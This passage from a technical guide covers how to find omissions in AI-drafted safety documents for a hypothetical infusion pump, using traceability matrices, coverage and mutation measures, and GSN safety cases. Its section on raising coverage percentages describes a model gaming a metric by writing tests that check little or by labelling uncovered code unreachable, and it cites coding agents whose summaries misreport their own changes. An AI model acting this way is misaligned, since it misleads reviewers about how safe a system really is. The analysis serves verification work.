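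The researchers scored each ranking by how often it placed a category with deleted requirements above an untouched one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Whole category deleted | Category thinned out |
|---|---|---|
| Count deficit, no language model | 0.875 | 0.732 |
| GPT-5.1 with this project's text only | 0.714 | 0.487 |
| GPT-5.1 with counts from earlier projects too | 0.880 | 0.639 |

The counts from earlier projects accounted for most of the improvement. GPT-5.1 could often tell that a specification lacked a usual topic, but without the counts it did no better than chance at noticing that a topic had unusually few requirements. With the counts, it did about as well as the formula when a whole category was missing, but the formula did better when some of the category's requirements remained.

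The test favours the formula, because deleting requirements changes what the formula counts. The study didn't test for gaps that leave the count unchanged, such as a missing condition. Legal requirements were the hardest category to recover, and rare categories were generally harder than common ones. That is a drawback for compliance work, but a clause-by-clause list should cover legal duties better.

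More comparison projects didn't reliably help either. Six of the seven methods did worse at finding deleted categories in a mixed collection of 79 projects than in one of 15. A few closely related pumps may be a better reference than a large archive of assorted devices. But if the manufacturer overlooked magnetic fields when documenting every earlier pump, the comparison will make the omission look normal.

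### The pump's 60 obligations

The hypothetical pump team builds its list from three sources other than its 40 written requirements, because it also wants to find out what those requirements are missing.

| Source | Candidates | Repeats removed | Obligations kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clauses of standards and regulations | 27 | 3 | 24 |
| Five control actions, each in four ways | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Incident reports | 25 | 9 | 16 |
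| Total | 72 | 12 | 60 |

One of the nine repeated reports describes free flow after a nurse opened the door. The list already has an entry for a clamp that stays open, so the team adds the report to that entry as a second source. The team then uses guide words, a domain model and two earlier pump specifications as cross-checks. These add no entries in this example, since a clause already covers reverse flow, but they might well add some in a real project.

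Removing repeats can cause an omission. "Blockage alarm at a high flow rate" and "blockage alarm at a low flow rate" look alike, but a test of one doesn't satisfy the other. The team should merge two entries only if any text that met one would also meet the other. When in doubt, it should keep both, because a duplicate adds only a few minutes of checking and slightly distorts the recall figure.

Shared wording is a poor guide to which entries match. When Tetteh and colleagues compared hazard lists from pairs of models, matching by shared words paired 19.6% of the hazards, while matching by meaning paired 70.7%. A search for repeated words would therefore leave many duplicates on the list. Matching by meaning finds more candidates for merging, but a person should decide whether two similar entries require the same thing.

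These sources produced sixty obligations, but more may apply to the pump. Estimating how many are still missing takes a separate method.

### Where a model can help

Using a model is safest when a person can check its output against a fixed source. For example, a model can split a clause into obligations, which a reviewer then compares with the original sentence. It can also propose text for the 20 control-action entries once people have approved the diagram. Models are better at giving a rule than at listing every item it covers, so it makes sense to ask for a rule such as "four entries for every control action" and have software generate the entries.

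Models can also suggest additions. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o collect candidate requirements by extracting them from existing prompts, brainstorming possible failures, and studying errors in sample outputs. The researchers removed near-duplicates and overly specific items. Three people then independently chose the requirements they considered important, and a requirement stayed if at least one of them chose it. This is a good rule for a safety list too, because a majority vote could remove a hazard that only one reviewer, such as a pharmacist, understands.

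Deleting an entry is riskier than adding one, because reviewers can't see a hazard that was wrongly removed from the list. A model can propose that an entry is irrelevant or a duplicate, but a named person should approve the deletion. The model also shouldn't decide when the list is finished.

Giving the finished list to the model that drafts the hazard analysis will probably improve the draft, but the team will still need to check it. Yang and colleagues found that models' accuracy in following stated requirements dropped by up to 19% as prompts grew from one requirement to 19. Drafting a few obligations at a time may work better than putting all 60 into one prompt.

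### Recording exclusions

Some candidates won't apply to the pump. According to Koopman's unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, a developer may leave out topics that don't apply to a specific vehicle. The pump team still has to record why it left a candidate out.

An exclusion record needs the candidate and its source, the reason, the evidence, the person who approved it, and any change that would reopen the question. The pump's record might read: "Interference with the wireless link. Excluded because this model has no radio. Evidence: parts list, revision C. Approved by the safety lead. Reopen if a later version adds a radio." Excluded candidates stay in the record but don't count towards the 60. Undecided candidates need a separate status so that nobody mistakes them for reasoned exclusions.

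The reason for leaving a hazard off the list must also be good enough. "The pump has no radio" is a strong reason because anyone can check it against the design. "The manual forbids use near MRI scanners" is much weaker because it depends on every nurse reading and following the manual, and the hospital's report shows that someone took the pump past a scanner anyway. The team should therefore keep magnetic fields on the list and require the hazard analysis to address them.

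## Tracing each obligation into the draft and back

The pump team now has a list of 60 obligations and an AI-drafted plan with 75 tests. To compare them, the team builds a traceability matrix, a table that records which tests check which obligations. NASA's software engineering handbook describes such tables as the most common way to record two-way links.

Forward tracing means starting from an obligation and looking for a test that covers it. If there is none, the plan probably has an omission. Backward tracing means starting from a test and looking for the obligation it serves. If there is none, the model may have invented the test, or the list of obligations may be incomplete. At NASA, if a team decides that an untraced item is necessary, it adds the missing requirement to the project.

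Backward tracing is one of the few checks that can reveal a gap in the reference list, but only when the draft contains something the list lacks.

### Reading the links

In the pump's matrix, 48 obligations link to at least one test and 12 link to none, which suggests a coverage of 48/60, or 80%. Seven tests have no obligation. A few rows look like this:

| Obligation | Linked test | What the test does | Result |
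|---|---|---|---|
| Blockage alarm sounds within the time limit at 1 millilitre per hour | T14 | Clamps the line at that rate and times the alarm | Met |
| Air alarm sounds at every flow rate | T18 | "Verify the air alarm" | Named only |
| Door clamp stays closed while the door is open | T31 | Measures flow for ten minutes with the door open | Met |
| Pump stays safe near a strong magnet | none | – | Missing |
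| none | T70 | Checks that the pump reconnects to the wireless network | No obligation |
| none | T73 | Checks the flow rate when mains power fails | No obligation |

The team then reads every linked test. For six of the 48 obligations, the tests mention the obligation but don't check its condition, as with T18. Real coverage is therefore 42 of 60 obligations, or 70%. The team must write tests for 12 obligations and repair the tests for another six.

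A test can also pass without creating the condition it is meant to check. *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation* (2026) describes this problem in AI-written checks on chip designs. If a check refers to signals that don't match the design, it can pass without testing anything and inflate the reported coverage. A pump test for the rule "whenever the line is blocked, the alarm sounds" will also pass if nobody blocks the line.

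Weak links are easier to spot when the matrix has an extra column for justifying each link. NVIDIA's *Traceability to ISO 26262* connects clauses of a road-vehicle safety standard to steps in a software development process. Each row also includes an argument for why those steps are sufficient, based only on the steps listed in that row. In the pump's matrix, the words "verify the air alarm" would not be enough to show that the alarm works at every flow rate.

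Four of the seven tests without an obligation concern a wireless link. The pump has no radio, so the model invented the feature and the team deletes the tests. The other three concern the switch from mains power to the battery, which the pump does perform. The team records this as a candidate obligation, and the list stays at 60 until someone decides whether to add it.

Before acting on either group, the team should compare the 12 obligations that have no test with the seven tests that have no obligation. An obligation about a "blockage" and a test of an "occlusion" could belong together even though nobody linked them. In this example the team finds no such pairs.

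### What aviation and road-vehicle standards require

DO-178C is a standard for aircraft software. According to Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C*, a guide from a company that sells requirements tools, the US Federal Aviation Administration accepts it as a way to show compliance. A checklist by the certification consultancy AirworthinessCert (2023) asks whether the project's trace data shows links in both directions between:

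- high-level and low-level software requirements
- low-level requirements and source code
- software requirements and test cases
- test cases and test procedures
- test procedures and test results

The pump's matrix covers only the third of these. An obligation may have a good test in the plan but no written procedure for running it, or a procedure that nobody has carried out. A reviewer who wants to know whether the pump is safe, and not just whether the plan is complete, has to trace each obligation to a test result.

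ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, is less specific about the assessor's task. Electronic Design's *Making ISO 26262 Traceability Practical* (2022) reports that assessors should consider whether the manufacturer manages its requirements adequately, including tracing them in both directions, but that the standard doesn't explain how to judge this. An assessor who checked only that links exist would pass the pump's matrix once the 12 empty rows had tests, even if the six weak tests were unchanged.

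### An AI drafting system with gap markers

Some drafting systems look for gaps before and during writing. *From Data to Evidence*, a paper by Mandelli, Wang and O'Reara for the PSAM 2026 conference on probabilistic safety assessment, describes one from Idaho National Laboratory. This system is separate from the Microsoft tool that the laboratory tried on another reactor. It was applied to the safety analysis report for a small research reactor at Idaho State University. Federal guidance specifies the topics that each section of such a report must cover.

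The system works as follows:

1. **Required topics.** A template for each section lists the topics it must address and the regulatory basis for each.
2. **Evidence check.** Before any drafting, the software searches the reactor's documents and scores how closely the passages it finds match each topic. If no passage reaches the threshold, it warns the analyst, who can add a document or change the search.
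3. **Not-applicable declarations.** The template also names systems that this reactor doesn't have, such as emergency core cooling. For these, the software inserts a short statement and doesn't ask the model to write anything.
4. **Gap markers.** The model must cite a passage for every factual claim. Where the passages don't cover a required topic, it must insert a gap marker. The software combines these markers with the earlier warnings into one gap record.
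5. **Grounding check.** After drafting, the software compares each sentence with the passages. It flags any sentence whose best similarity score is below 0.30, so that a person can review it.

Only some of these steps can catch omissions:

| Step | Missing topics | Unsupported statements |
|---|---|---|
| Required topics | Defines what to look for | No |
| Evidence check | Yes, if the search finds nothing similar | No |
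| Not-applicable declarations | No, but they record exclusions | Prevent descriptions of absent systems |
| Gap markers | Yes, if the model inserts one | No |
| Grounding check | No | Yes |

The system processed 53 sections in about 90 minutes, using about 140 documents. Six sections are not-applicable declarations, and the model drafted the other 47. Of those, 28 (60%) contained gap markers, 201 in total. Mandelli and colleagues attribute the markers to incomplete source documents and used them to decide which documents to look for next. Such markers may also help later reviewers, as placeholders did in the deleted-line tests.

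The first run also had several failures. Three sections repeated themselves, one for more than 180,000 characters, because the model kept producing gap markers. Drafting of another section stopped because its evidence was too long for the model. In six cases, the system described equipment that the reactor doesn't have, because nobody had yet declared that equipment not applicable. The team corrected the templates and settings, redrafted nine sections, and reports that this resolved every failure.

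Two sections had errors about the fuel. One described it as highly enriched uranium, although the reactor uses low-enriched uranium. The other omitted the fuel's unusual composition, uranium dioxide in polyethylene. (The paper's results table lists four critical factual errors, but the text describes only these two.)

The missing composition was found only in a review after the run. In both fuel sections, the search had returned general guidance written for other types of reactor. Passages about those reactors' fuel are similar to the topic "fuel", so they probably satisfied the evidence check and gave the model enough material to write a paragraph without a marker. The grounding check couldn't catch the omission because the draft had no sentence about the composition to examine.

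Mandelli and colleagues overstate what the gap record shows when they write that it shows exactly which topics the draft covers. They describe no step that checks the finished text for each required topic. The 201 markers are gaps that the system recorded, and nobody has counted the ones it missed. Forward tracing would add the missing check. For the row "composition of the fuel", the reviewer would look for a matching sentence in the draft and find none.

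### Test generators that keep no record

Many AI systems that write tests don't record which requirement each test came from. *AI-Driven Test Case Generation from Natural Language Requirements* (Folorunsho and Reza, 2026) surveyed 26 studies of systems that turn written requirements into tests. None of the studies of fully generative systems, in which a language model writes the tests directly, had a formal record linking requirements to tests.

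Only three systems had such a record, and all three restricted how people could write the requirements. One of them, UMTG, requires use cases to follow a fixed template. It converts the sentences in them into formal constraints and uses a solver to generate the test data. In two industrial case studies on cars, its tests covered every scenario that experts had designed, along with some critical ones they hadn't considered.

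The survey's search ended in October 2025, so newer tools may do better. A language model can also write an obligation's number beside each test. But a team that receives 75 tests without links to the obligations has to reconstruct those links, and 60 obligations would give 60 × 75 = 4,500 possible pairs of obligation and test.

### How accurately models recover links

Models can help with this reconstruction. *TraceLLM* (Alturayeif, Ahmad and Hassine, 2026) gave a model one pair of items at a time and asked whether they were linked, for example whether a test case tested a use case. The model answered only yes or no. In the main comparison, the prompt also included two example pairs.

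| Items linked | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Use cases and test cases (healthcare) | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| Use cases and interaction diagrams (healthcare) | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Requirements and regulations (healthcare) | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| Requirements and design elements (aerospace) | 0.40 | 0.82 |

Both figures here count links, not obligations. When the aim is to find omissions, wrong links are more dangerous than missed ones, although traceability researchers usually give recall more weight because a person can discard a wrong link but may never find a missing one. A wrong link makes an untested obligation look tested, so nobody has a reason to check it again. Someone will soon notice a missed link, because it makes an obligation look untested when a test for it exists.

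Suppose there are really 80 links between the pump's obligations and its tests. At the accuracy in the first row, a model would find about 74 of them and propose about 54 wrong ones. If the wrong links fell at random across the 60 obligations, each obligation would have a 60% chance of getting at least one. About seven of the 12 untested obligations would then appear to have a test. A reviewer would find the wrong links by reading the 128 proposed ones, which is much less work than reading 4,500 pairs.

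Small changes in a prompt's wording can alter the results a lot. When Alturayeif and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini whether a design element "directly" fulfils a requirement, instead of whether it "fulfils" it, precision rose from 0.38 to 0.49 with no loss of recall. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B rejected nearly every pair when given a prompt that also included "directly". The study's models all date from 2024, and the researchers conclude that people still need to review the links.

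A newer study used GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, on the harder task of linking requirements to program code. Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches*, tested it on three software projects. These are the averages:

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the 20 most similar files, then judge each one | 44% | 42% |
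| Read all the code, with a cautious prompt | 44% | 50% |
| Read all the code, with a prompt that prefers extra links to missed ones | 18% | 81% |
| Two models argue for and against links, and a third decides | 25% | 71% |

The search was the main limit on the first method. The 20 files it returned included on average only 59.5% of the true links, and a better model couldn't recover the rest. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 in this method raised average precision from 28% to 44% but lowered recall from 51% to 42%, because GPT-5 accepted fewer links. The pump's 75 tests are short enough to fit in one prompt, so the team can skip the search.

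The team could also run both the cautious prompt and the broad one. An obligation with no link under either prompt is a strong candidate for an omission. Obligations linked only under the broad prompt should be among the first that a person reads.

These benchmarks come with a list of true links, which real projects usually lack. *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (2026) had no such list for its links between project goals and online discussions, so it reports no recall for them. The published figures may not apply to a pump team's documents, but the team could estimate its own recall by having two engineers trace a sample of obligations by hand.

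### Links made by shared wording

Many methods find links by looking for similar words, which can make them miss real links and report false ones. In the study by Banerjee and colleagues, one requirement describes how a tourist submits feedback about a site. Six code files implement it, but the search-based method found only the two whose vocabulary was close to the requirement's. One of the missed files never mentions feedback, visits, ratings or comments. Another devotes only 30 of its 281 lines to the relevant check.

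Similar words can also suggest a link that doesn't exist. In the same project, a file called "Tourist" contains only an on-screen form, but its name could lead a model to link it to any requirement about tourist data. Similarly, a model could link the pump's low-flow blockage alarm to a high-flow test, which would hide the missing low-flow test.

*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) notes that methods for linking requirements to tests assume either a shared vocabulary or labelled examples to learn from. Informal prompts may offer neither. Numbering the obligations and requiring the drafting model to cite those numbers therefore helps, though the model then decides which passages correspond to which obligations.

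### Links that the drafting model supplies for itself

A model that writes "T18 covers obligation 23" is making a claim about its own work. If it misinterpreted obligation 23 when writing the test, it may well repeat the mistake when adding the link. Banerjee and colleagues cite earlier evidence that coding agents' summaries of their own changes don't always match the changes.

Such links can still be useful, as *TraceDev* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found with a system that writes software from use cases. One part of the system links each requirement to the design and each design element to the code. When a link is missing, it notifies the parts that write the design and code, which then try to fill the gap, for up to three rounds. The paper's example of an omission this is meant to catch is code from another AI system that ignored the condition that the user must already be logged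 in.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash on a tourism project, TraceDev's code had a success rate of 53.6% on functional tests, compared with 23.4% and 18.7% for two other systems. Tracing was one of several differences between the systems, so it may not explain the whole improvement. The success rate also shows that links don't guarantee working code. TraceDev links a design element to the code when it finds a matching definition or call, but a function with the right name can still do the wrong thing.

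It is safer to treat the drafting model's links as proposals and have someone else check them. *ReqToCode* (2026) suggests using a language model to check whether the code in an existing link plausibly does what the requirement intends, and to pass doubtful cases to a person. This is a narrower task than searching for links, but the checker should still be a different model from the one that wrote the draft, and it should be given the obligation and the test without the drafting model's explanation.

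### Links left stale after a change

A matrix that was correct when the team built it can become wrong when a requirement changes. Suppose the time limit for the blockage alarm at 1 millilitre per hour falls from ten minutes to five. Test T14 still allows ten minutes and still passes. The matrix still links it to the obligation, so a reviewer who counts links will see no change in coverage.

*R2Code* (2026) describes missing, outdated and inconsistent links as frequent in software that keeps changing. Banerjee and colleagues add that teams often postpone updating their links or never update them. The matrix then loses one of its main benefits, which is showing which tests to reread after a requirement changes. NASA gives this benefit as a reason to keep links.

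Regenerating a document with AI makes the problem worse. In a new version of the pump's test plan, T14 might test the battery, but an old matrix would still link it to the blockage alarm. The team should either keep permanent identifiers for its tests or rebuild the matrix after every new draft.

Software can detect many stale links. The Idaho system stores each source passage with a hash, a short code computed from the text that changes if the text does. The pump team could store two hashes with every link, one for the obligation and one for the test. If either hash changed, the software would mark the link as unchecked until someone had reread both texts.

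The Idaho system also compares figures across the finished sections. It found that two chapters gave different values for the reactor's rated power, because one source contained a design limit from before an amendment. If both chapters had used the old value, the comparison would have missed the error.

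## What coverage numbers show about a test plan

The pump team's matrix showed that its tests properly check 42 of 60 obligations, or 70%. When the team runs those tests on the pump's software, its tools will report other coverage figures, which may be much higher. The tests could execute every line of code without properly checking the other 18 obligations.

The figures differ because they count different things. The computer scientist John Regehr explains that a coverage measure maps each run of a program to a set of targets, such as the functions in the source code. As with recall, anything outside that set does not affect the percentage.

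### What each measure counts

Requirements coverage, the figure from the matrix, counts written obligations. Structural coverage counts parts of the code. These lines handle flow rates above the pump's maximum of 1,200 millilitres per hour:

```
if (rate > MAX_RATE) {
    sound_alarm();
}
run_motor(rate);
```

Statement coverage is the share of statements that the tests execute. A single test at 1,300 millilitres per hour executes all three statements here and scores 100%. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that the tests produce. The same test scores only 50%, because the rate is never within the limit. A second test, at 100 millilitres per hour, raises branch coverage to 100%.

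Some decisions combine several conditions. Suppose the pump stops its motor if there is air in the line or the line is blocked. A test with air and a test with a normal line cover both branches, although neither involves a blockage. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires evidence that each condition can change the outcome by itself, so the plan needs a third test with a blockage and no air. Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain note in *Covered Is Not Checked* (2026) that the aviation standard DO-178C requires MC/DC for software at its highest assurance level. Ten conditions have 1,024 combinations, but MC/DC can take as few as 11 tests.

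Combinatorial coverage counts combinations of inputs and settings. If the pump has four settings with three values each, there are 3⁴ = 81 combinations. A team can instead aim to test every pair of values from different settings. Four settings form six pairs, each with nine combinations of values, for a total of 54. Nine well-chosen tests can cover all 54, but they may miss a fault that appears only when three settings have particular values.

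Scenario coverage counts how many operating situations from a list a test plan covers. The list might include an overnight infusion at home or a transfer between wards on battery power. People write the list, so a plan can cover 20 out of 20 scenarios and still miss one that nobody thought of, such as a trip past an MRI scanner.

### A fault in code that nobody wrote

The specification for the code above requires the pump to sound an alarm and stop the motor when the rate exceeds the maximum. The code only sounds the alarm.

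If the test at 1,300 millilitres per hour checks only for the alarm, both tests pass. Statement and branch coverage are 100%, even though the pump keeps delivering the drug too fast. Nobody wrote the line that stops the motor, so no coverage tool can highlight it as untested. Checking that the motor has stopped would reveal the fault, but it wouldn't change either percentage.

A missing input can hide a fault in the same way. Google Testing Blog's *Understanding Your Coverage Data* (2008) describes a function that can return a fatal error, a recoverable error or success. The calling code handles the fatal error and treats everything else as success. Tests for the fatal error and for success reach 100% coverage. A test for the recoverable error would expose the bug, but it adds no coverage, so it looks redundant.

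Researchers have known about this limit for half a century. *Toward a theory of test data selection* (Goodenough and Gerhart, 1975) showed by example that testing all of a program's statements, predicates or paths is not usually enough. The textbook chapter *Structural Testing* (2007) describes "missing path faults", which arise when a program doesn't implement part of its specification. According to *Code Sophistication* (2022), a study by Hemmati found that such omissions were the largest category of errors that code coverage criteria left undetected.

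The share of all software faults that are omissions is harder to estimate. The software writer Robert Glass put missing logic paths at roughly 35% of defects, and unusual combinations of paths at another 40%. The blogger John D. Cook adds the two together and suggests that three quarters of bugs are omissions. That estimate is probably too high, because a faulty combination of paths can consist entirely of code that exists.

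### Requirements first, then code

Safety standards deal with part of this problem by starting from the requirements. *Assisted Coverage Closure* (2015) explains that DO-178C and the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 both call for requirements-driven tests, and use code coverage to assess how thorough those tests are. For the pump, the procedure would be:

1. Engineers write tests for each obligation, taking the expected results from the specification and not from the code.
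2. They run the tests. The test for excessive flow fails because the motor keeps running.
3. They measure which parts of the code no test executed.
4. They find out why, then correct the tests, the requirements or the code.

Suppose the tests cover 940 of the software's 1,000 branches. The other 60 might have four different explanations:

| Branches | What the code does | Explanation | Response |
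|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Switches to the battery when mains voltage falls slowly | The only power test unplugs the pump | Add a test |
| 15 | Gives an extra dose when the patient presses a button | No requirement mentions the button | Add the requirement and tests, or remove the feature |
| 12 | Controls a radio from an earlier model | The pump has no radio | Remove the code |
| 8 | Responds to a memory failure | Engineers can't safely cause the failure on a real pump | Record a justification |

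The 15 branches for the extra dose are especially useful because they show that the reference list is incomplete. The eight branches for memory failure may be acceptable. *Integration-First Structural Coverage for Embedded Software* (2026) gives several legitimate reasons for a coverage gap, including states that would be unsafe to provoke, but requires a written justification that engineers can trace to the affected code.

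This procedure still misses some omissions. *Faults of Omission* (Marick, 2000) distinguishes omissions in coding, design and requirements. Tests based on requirements are good at finding coding omissions, such as the missing command to stop the motor. Coverage reveals an omission from the requirements only if a programmer wrote code for the missing function anyway and no test happens to execute it. If neither the requirements nor the code deals with magnetic fields, every test can pass and every branch can run despite the omission.

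### Small faults inserted on purpose

A test can also execute code without checking its result. A test needs an oracle, the part that decides whether the result is correct. *A Brief Survey on Oracle-based Test Adequacy Metrics* (2022) points out that a test suite with no oracles can reach 100% code coverage.

Mutation testing measures whether the tests notice faults. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. These copies are called mutants, and a test "kills" a mutant if its result differs from the result on the original program. The score leaves out equivalent mutants, whose changes make no difference to the program's behaviour:

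$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{mutants killed}}{\text{all non-equivalent mutants}}$$

In the pump's code, a tool might delete the alarm, delete the command to run the motor, or replace "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The test at 1,300 millilitres per hour kills the first mutant, and the test at 100 kills the second. The third survives until someone adds a test at exactly 1,200, where the alarm should stay silent.

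The three tests now kill all three mutants, but none of them checks that the motor stops above the maximum. The code had no stop command for the tool to delete. Mutation testing can therefore reveal missing tests of existing behaviour, such as the test at exactly 1,200, but it is a poor way to find behaviour that is missing from the code.

Rahman and colleagues used a related method on eleven open-source Java projects. They forced each decision that the tests had reached to go the other way, then reran those tests. For 18% of the covered branch outcomes, no test failed. Some of these undetected changes may be harmless. Of the 22 they examined, about a third left the program's results unchanged, while half needed a new test input, rather than a stricter check, to be detected. The gap still matters for safety because other faults in the code these outcomes controlled were also more likely to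 go undetected.

### What AI-written tests leave out

In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) looked for specific gaps in tests instead of relying on one overall score. They had four models write tests for 895 complex Java functions, using four prompting methods. Of the 14,320 resulting test files, 10,329 ran successfully and contained real tests.

The researchers then worked out which inputs each function's tests should include. The tests covered over 93% of the true and false values, but only 38.8% of empty inputs, 34.8% of null inputs (where a value is absent) and 23.8% of negative numbers. When the researchers disabled an error handler, the tests detected the change only 10% of the time. For the pump, this pattern would mean many tests at ordinary flow rates and few with a blank drug name or a failed sensor.

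Some of these gaps may not matter, since the researchers inferred most of the expected inputs from data types, and a negative number isn't important to every function. Their analysis also couldn't determine the value of 29.3% of the inputs. But when GPT-5.4 planned the test cases before writing them, its coverage of null inputs rose from 33% to 66%.

Shi and colleagues derived their expectations from the code, so a function that the programmer forgot would not count as a gap.

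### When a model tests its own code

Tests can also run faulty code and still pass. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, using five models that wrote both programs and tests. They selected 6,066 faulty programs that fewer than a quarter of the available tests could expose. They then assembled small groups of AI-written tests that reached the highest available score on one measure.

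| Measure the tests maximised | Faults triggered | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 32.9% | about 1–2% |
| Branch coverage | 38.9% | about 1–2% |
| Mutation score | 32.2% | about 1–2% |

A test triggers a fault if it makes the faulty program behave differently from a correct one. It detects the fault only if it also fails because of that difference. The large gap between the two columns came mainly from wrong expected results. The models had seen the faulty code and often used its behaviour as the expected result.

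The 1–2% detection rate covers only the harder faults, because the researchers had excluded the easy ones, which were the majority. When they hid the code and asked for expected results based on the task description, detection improved by only about 6.6 percentage points on average.

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) tested how the order of work affects fault detection, using the same five models. The tests detected about 14% of the faults when a model wrote them in the same conversation as its faulty program, and 25% when it wrote them in a new conversation from the task description alone. Average line coverage was about 95% to 99% for every model in both arrangements, so a coverage report would not have revealed the difference.

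Asking the models to reason step by step or to verify their tests didn't make up for having seen the code. On the one benchmark where the researchers tried it, models wrote better tests from a deliberately vague task description than from a full description with the faulty code attached. A model that has just written the pump's alarm without the stop command may well write a test for the alarm alone. Hiding the code helps, but the tests still missed three quarters of the faults in this study.

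The usefulness of a coverage figure also depends on whether the tests were written from correct code. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026) found a moderate correlation between coverage and bug detection when models wrote tests from correct code, but a weak one when the code was faulty. A team testing new software doesn't know whether its code is correct, so it can't tell which result applies.

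Models can write effective tests when they are given details of the fault. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), AI-written tests caught 20 of 29 real Python faults, while the projects' existing human-written tests caught 5. The comparison favored the model, which had a description of each bug and the code that fixed it. The result supports using AI to write a test after someone has found a fault, so that the fault can't return unnoticed.

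### Measuring coverage of the prompt

In July 2026, *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* proposed counting the requirements in a prompt instead of lines of code. The method works as follows:

1. Software splits the prompt into separate requirement sentences.
2. A language model estimates how well a test fits the whole prompt. The researchers call a poor fit "surprise".
3. The software increases the model's attention to one sentence and measures the surprise again.
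4. If the surprise falls by more than a set amount, the test counts as covering that sentence.

The prompt coverage score is the number of covered sentences in the prompt divided by the total. In one example, the prompt specifies a function that averages the whole numbers from n to m and returns −1 if n is greater than m. The faulty code omits the −1 rule. Either of two ordinary tests executes all of the code, so adding a test of the missing rule doesn't increase code coverage. Prompt coverage would mark that rule as untested.

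The researchers also had GPT-4.1 nano write extra tests, guided by either the prompt's uncovered requirements or the uncovered code. On two sets of programming tasks, the tests guided by requirements detected 48.9% and 57.4% of the faults, compared with 18.2% and 23.5% for the tests guided by code. The tests guided by code still found nine faults that the others missed.

This comparison probably overstates the benefit of the measure itself. The model guided by code coverage was given the faulty program, and Konstantinou and colleagues found that this alone makes tests worse. The tasks were also short Python exercises, far simpler than a pump specification. The pump team already gets much of the same benefit from its matrix.

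### Telling a model to raise the percentage

Trying to increase coverage can find real faults. In *GapForge*, Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a model write programs to reach untested code in two widely used compilers, which translate source code into machine code. In 72 hours, the tests reached 68.13% and 69.11% of the compilers' core code, more than any of the eight other methods tried. They also found 12 real failures, including eight crashes, which a tester can recognise without knowing exactly what the compiler should have produced.

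The pump's missing stop command is different, because a tester has to know the specification to notice it. A model told only to "reach 95% branch coverage" could do so with tests that run the code but check very little. It could also classify uncovered code as unreachable. Excluding the pump's 60 uncovered branches this way would raise coverage from 94% (940 of 1,000) to 100% (940 of 940) without any new tests.

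Automatic filters can make this worse. *Who Verifies the Builder?*, a 2026 paper on independent assurance, describes a tool at Meta that accepts an AI-written test only if it builds, passes reliably and increases coverage. These rules make sense for adding tests to code that already works, but they would exclude the test that checks whether the pump's motor stops, because it fails and adds no coverage. A pump team using such a filter should have a person review failing tests before discarding them.

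It would be better to ask the model to explain why each uncovered branch exists, name the obligation it serves, and propose a test whose expected result comes from the specification. If the model can't find an obligation, it should report the branch to the team instead of inventing a reason for it.

### What each measure can reveal

| Measure | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
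| Requirements coverage | A listed obligation with no test | An obligation missing from the list |
| Statement coverage | Code that no test executes | Code that nobody wrote |
| Branch coverage | A decision outcome that no test produces | A case for which the code has no branch |
| MC/DC | A condition that no test shows to matter | A condition that the programmer left out |
| Combinatorial coverage | Listed values that no test combines | A setting or value missing from the list |
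| Scenario coverage | A listed situation that no test includes | A situation that nobody listed |
| Mutation score | A change to the code that no test notices | Missing behaviour, which leaves no code to change |
| Prompt coverage | A sentence in the prompt with no matching test | A requirement missing from the prompt |

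## Finding missing hazards, assumptions and counter-evidence in a safety case

The pump team's test results become evidence in its safety case. Engineers often draw these arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), whose main elements Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, describe. A goal is a claim, a strategy is the reasoning that splits a goal into smaller ones, and a solution is the evidence at the bottom. Engineers can also attach the context, their assumptions and their justifications. Part of the pump's case might look like this:

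```
Goal 1: The pump is acceptably safe in hospitals and at home.
  Assumption: All hazards have been identified.
  Strategy: Argue over each identified hazard.
    Goal 2: Free flow cannot harm the patient.
      Strategy: Argue over each position of the door.
        Goal 2.1: No drug flows when the door is open.
          Solution: Test report 12 (200 openings, no flow).
        Goal 2.2: When the door is shut, drug flows only if the motor runs.
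          Solution: Test report 15.
    Goal 3: Air in the line cannot reach the patient.
      Solution: Test report 18.
```

Every goal has something beneath it, and every test report is genuine. The argument still has serious gaps.

### The assumption that the hazard list is complete

The strategy under Goal 1 deals with hazards one at a time, so it can't show anything about a hazard that isn't on the list. The assumption is meant to cover unlisted hazards. It comes word for word from a standard GSN example that Yan and colleagues reproduce. One goal in that example is that the team has eliminated or sufficiently mitigated all *identified* hazards. A team that had identified only one hazard could meet that goal by eliminating or sufficiently mitigating that one.

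A reviewer should ask the team to replace the assumption with a claim it can support, such as "we searched for hazards by methods suited to this pump and followed up everything we found". The reviewer can then ask:

- What did each method or source add that the others had missed?
- Did the people who use, clean and repair the pump take part?
- Was the latest search still finding new hazards?
- What has changed in the pump or its use since then?

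If a hospital report led the team to add the MRI scanner to the hazard list a week before they signed the safety case, the list probably needs more work. The new claim is weaker than "all hazards have been identified", but a reviewer can check it.

### A split that doesn't cover the whole

The case divides free flow by the position of the door. This relies on an extra claim that nobody wrote down: "If no drug flows with the door open, and none flows with it shut unless the motor runs, free flow cannot harm the patient." A reviewer can test any split in three steps:

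1. Write out the extra claim that the parts cover the whole.
2. Ask what supports it.
3. Try to describe a situation in which every part is true and the whole is false.

The split into door open and door shut misses a hazard, even though it covers every position of the door. A nurse could take the tubing out of the pump without disconnecting it from the patient. The drug could then run freely even with the door shut.

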